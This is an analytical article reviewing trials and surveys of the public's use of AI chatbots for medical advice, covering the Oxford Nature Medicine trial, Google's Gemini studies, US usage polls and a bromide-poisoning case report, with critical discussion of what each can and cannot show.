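Bean, Payne and colleagues published the best-known trial of this kind, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, the website the MIT team had used. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a severe headache after a night out, and revised them until all three agreed on the best next step. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended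 answers, listed the conditions that could explain each set of symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, chose a next step and named every condition they thought relevant. The conditions they named counted as a correct answer if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024.

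The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 1.76 times the odds of people using a model | No significant difference from people using a model |

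The models alone named a relevant condition almost every time, while people using them did so about a third of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts the group's share at no more than about 48%. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) and much of the news coverage described chatbots as "no better" than traditional methods. That is accurate for choosing what to do next, but it understates the chatbot users' disadvantage in naming a condition.

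The models were much weaker at choosing the next step, even when tested without a user. Someone who gave a model the whole scenario and copied its choice would still have been wrong about 44% of the time.

### Where the exchange broke down

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the chatbots had mentioned. At least one relevant condition came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell in two steps:

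model given the full scenario: 94.9%

model in conversation with a participant: about 69%

participant's final answer: under 34.5%

So about 26 percentage points were lost because of what participants told the chatbots and how the chatbots interpreted it, and at least another 34 were lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' answers.

In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 mentioned further symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a participant whose scenario described gallstones. This person reported severe stomach pain lasting an hour but not where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

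Doctors prevent this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study by Hampton and colleagues of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis. Exam questions don't test this skill because they already include the relevant facts.

Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, got different advice from GPT-4o after describing the symptoms differently. One reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and was told to go to an emergency room. A doctor would want to know about the sudden onset, though Bean and colleagues present the two messages as very similar.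 The chatbot's mistake was to reassure the first person without asking how the headache had started.

The second loss is more relevant to the MIT study. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. The confidence intervals don't overlap, so participants did better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random, but only slightly. The MIT experiment was too small to show whether lay people can tell better AI answers from worse ones. The Oxford trial suggests that they can, but hardly well enough to help them. Part of the second loss also comes from participants' shorter lists, which had fewer chances of including a correct condition.

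A few participants explained their choices. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident", the kind of trust that worried the MIT team. Another held back a detail and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

The models' exam scores did not predict how well people did when using them. The researchers gave the models licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. Tests that replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients didn't predict people's results either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they found different scenarios hard than real people did.

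The trial used invented patients, so it can't show whether people would do better or worse when asking about their own health. A person with a real headache knows when it started and doesn't have to find that detail in a page of text, but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, told the New York Times that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health.

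### OpenAI's reply and newer models

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had since phased out the model used in the study, and that the models behind ChatGPT were now much better at health questions. According to The Star, the company cited internal data showing fewer hallucinations and fewer errors in potentially urgent situations. It also said that current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

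The reply is partly right. The models' score for naming conditions was already close to 95%, so more medical knowledge could hardly have raised it. Better questions from the chatbot could reduce the first loss by drawing out a fuller history. They would do less about the second, because people would still have to choose among the chatbot's suggestions.

The models themselves may also still have difficulty judging urgency. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes a test at Mount Sinai in which researchers presented scenarios to ChatGPT. ChatGPT treated 52% of the emergencies as less serious than they were, including a case of diabetic ketoacidosis with impending respiratory failure. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said that it got textbook emergencies right but had difficulty when the timing was less clear. OpenAI objected that the test did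 not represent how people use ChatGPT. The 52% figure depends on which emergencies the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would underestimate real emergencies.

Google has run the larger recent studies with real users. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, to which they described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before suggesting diagnoses. Among users who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the researchers counted the chatbot as correct if its five suggestions included that diagnosis. The interviewing versions had 27.6% higher accuracy on average, and each significantly outperformed the user-led one.

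This is good evidence that asking questions helps with the first loss. But a list of five diagnoses gives the user even more to choose from than the Oxford participants had. The study also measured only the list's accuracy, not what people did after reading it.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied a safer use of AI, preparing to see a doctor. In the study, 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for a visit used either a plain chatbot or one that led them through a structured preparation, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Afterward, 73.8% of those who used the structured version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians who did not know the study's design reviewed completed conversations and judged the preparation comprehensive in 67.2% of those with the structured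 version and 50.6% of those with the plain one.

Patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. If patients' satisfaction is only weakly related to clinical quality, it is a poor substitute for an expert's check. The MIT team had the same concern. However, Tan and colleagues tested whether the correlation was stronger than 0.3, so a weaker one may well exist. They also had two-week follow-up surveys for only 95 conversations, too few to show much about the visits.

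Google also tested a chatbot in a clinic (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, although they corrected or added to up to six. With no stops among 98 patients, the true rate of conversations that would need stopping could still be as high as about 3% (95% confidence), and patients who use a chatbot at home have no physician watching.

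None of these Google studies had a group without AI, so they can't show whether people with a newer chatbot would do better than people with a search engine. In the Oxford study, the participants with a chatbot did worse.

### How many people ask AI about their health

Surveys can include people seeking advice about their own health, unlike trials with invented patients. In a November 2025 Gallup poll that asked American adults where they get medical information or advice, 16% included AI among their sources. In the same poll, 73% said they turn to a doctor or other professional at a practice they visit regularly, and 53% to websites of established medical authorities (Freedman, 2026, *Americans Are Still Reluctant To Trust AI for Health Advice*).

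A second Gallup survey, run with the nonprofit West Health at almost the same time, found more use. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 25% of more than 5,500 adults had used AI for health information or advice. Polls by Pew Research Center (2026) and the health policy organisation KFF produced figures that differed from both Gallup surveys. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) compares several of these polls, and the survey company SSRS gives details of KFF's poll.

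| Survey | Dates | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | November 2025 | AI as a source of medical information or advice | 16% |
| Pew Research Center | October 2025 | Health information from chatbots at least sometimes | About 20% |
| Raynes and Maese | October to December 2025 | AI for health information or advice in the past 30 days | 25% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | AI for health information or advice in the past year | 32% |

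Differences in question wording probably explain most of the spread in these figures. Someone who reads the AI summary above search results may say yes when asked directly about AI, but think only of websites when asked for their sources. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 55% of the recent users had used such a summary for health. The figures are also getting old. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports a rise over the following year, with the largest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over, an age group that the MIT study mostly missed.

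Most people still see doctors. In the Pew survey, about 85% got health information from health care providers at least sometimes, and they rated its accuracy higher than chatbot users rated the accuracy of what chatbots told them. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 59% of recent users had used AI for research before seeing a doctor, and 56% had done so afterward.

But 14% of recent users said that AI information had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, which doesn't fit their other figures. West Health (2026) puts the number of users at about 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The MIT team had warned of the opposite effect, that AI answers would send people to seek unnecessary care. The survey can't show how many of the skipped visits were for minor illnesses, such as colds, and how many were for something serious.

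Two users told Swenson and Sanders that they use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. A woman in Texas consults ChatGPT before scheduling appointments because it lets her know "if something's serious or not". An assistant principal in Alabama, who sometimes works 70 hours a week, uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment. Judging whether someone needs care was the task that the models in the Oxford trial did badly even without people involved. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard, advises against using chatbots to judge emergencies but recommends them before or after an appointment.

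### How distrust can go with heavy use and high ratings

In the West Health–Gallup survey, 33% of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI's health information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. Yet Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all people who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

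People can have good reasons to use a source they don't fully trust. About seven in ten recent users wanted quick answers, and about four in ten wanted help outside business hours. Among users with household incomes under $24,000 a year, 32% had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with household incomes of $180,000 or more. For many of the poorer users, the alternative may have been no advice at all. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the tools' advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than advice from a second cousin.

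This distrust is also compatible with high blind ratings. The surveys, like the label experiments, measure how people view AI as a source, whereas blind raters judge one text. Suppose a chatbot gets one health question in ten wrong. A user who knows this has good reason not to trust it strongly, but can't tell from the error rate which answer is wrong. If all ten read equally well, the same user might rate each one 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness, so general distrust protects people only if it leads them to check the answers.

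Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people on Prolific, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About 19% of these users had cross-checked the information, and about 48% had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. With only 63 users, the share who followed the advice could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%. Unlike the MIT participants, these users reported what they had done, but the survey didn't establish whether the advice was good.

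People may skip checking the advice partly because they trust their own judgment. In a KFF poll published in June 2026, most people who use AI or social media for health information were confident that they could tell true from false. The Oxford participants' choices among the chatbots' suggestions do little to justify that confidence.

### The bromide poisoning

News items in January 2026 discussed the MIT study alongside the case of a man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. His doctors' report, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more careful than most retellings.

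The 60-year-old came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had been avoiding chloride for three months, but a blood test showed too much of it because the usual test registers bromide as chloride. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks.

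Once he felt better, he said he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had found advice only on cutting the sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to try eliminating the chloride instead. He bought the bromide online after reading in a ChatGPT conversation that it can replace chloride. His doctors wrote that this was "likely for other purposes, such as cleaning".

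The laboratory result and his recovery leave little doubt that the man was poisoned. ChatGPT's part is less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. It noted that context matters but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Their test makes the man's story believable but doesn't show what he read. If the reply he got was about cleaning, it may have been correct, and eating bromide was his own idea. The exchange would then have failed much as the Oxford ones did, because he didn't say what the information was for and the chatbot didn't ask.

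The case also can't show what he would have done without ChatGPT. He already distilled his own water and kept to an extremely restrictive diet, and other people have poisoned themselves with bromide from supplements and sedatives without using AI. When Live Science covered the case in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI referred the reporter to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The surveys suggest that many people still use them for something close to that.

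One case is enough to prove that this kind of harm is possible, and it gives doctors a reason to ask confused patients what they have been reading. A rate of harm needs two more numbers:

rate of harm = people harmed by acting on AI advice / people who received AI advice

Nobody knows how many people AI medical advice has harmed, because doctors publish unusual cases and most harm never reaches a journal. According to OpenAI, more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information. Dividing one published poisoning by 40 million would make the advice look far too safe, and judging it by a collection of frightening stories makes it look far too dangerous. Stories of chatbots saving lives don't show how often that happens either. Even to estimate the risk from ChatGPT's advice about replacing chloride, researchers would also have to find the people who asked about it and kept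 eating ordinary salt.
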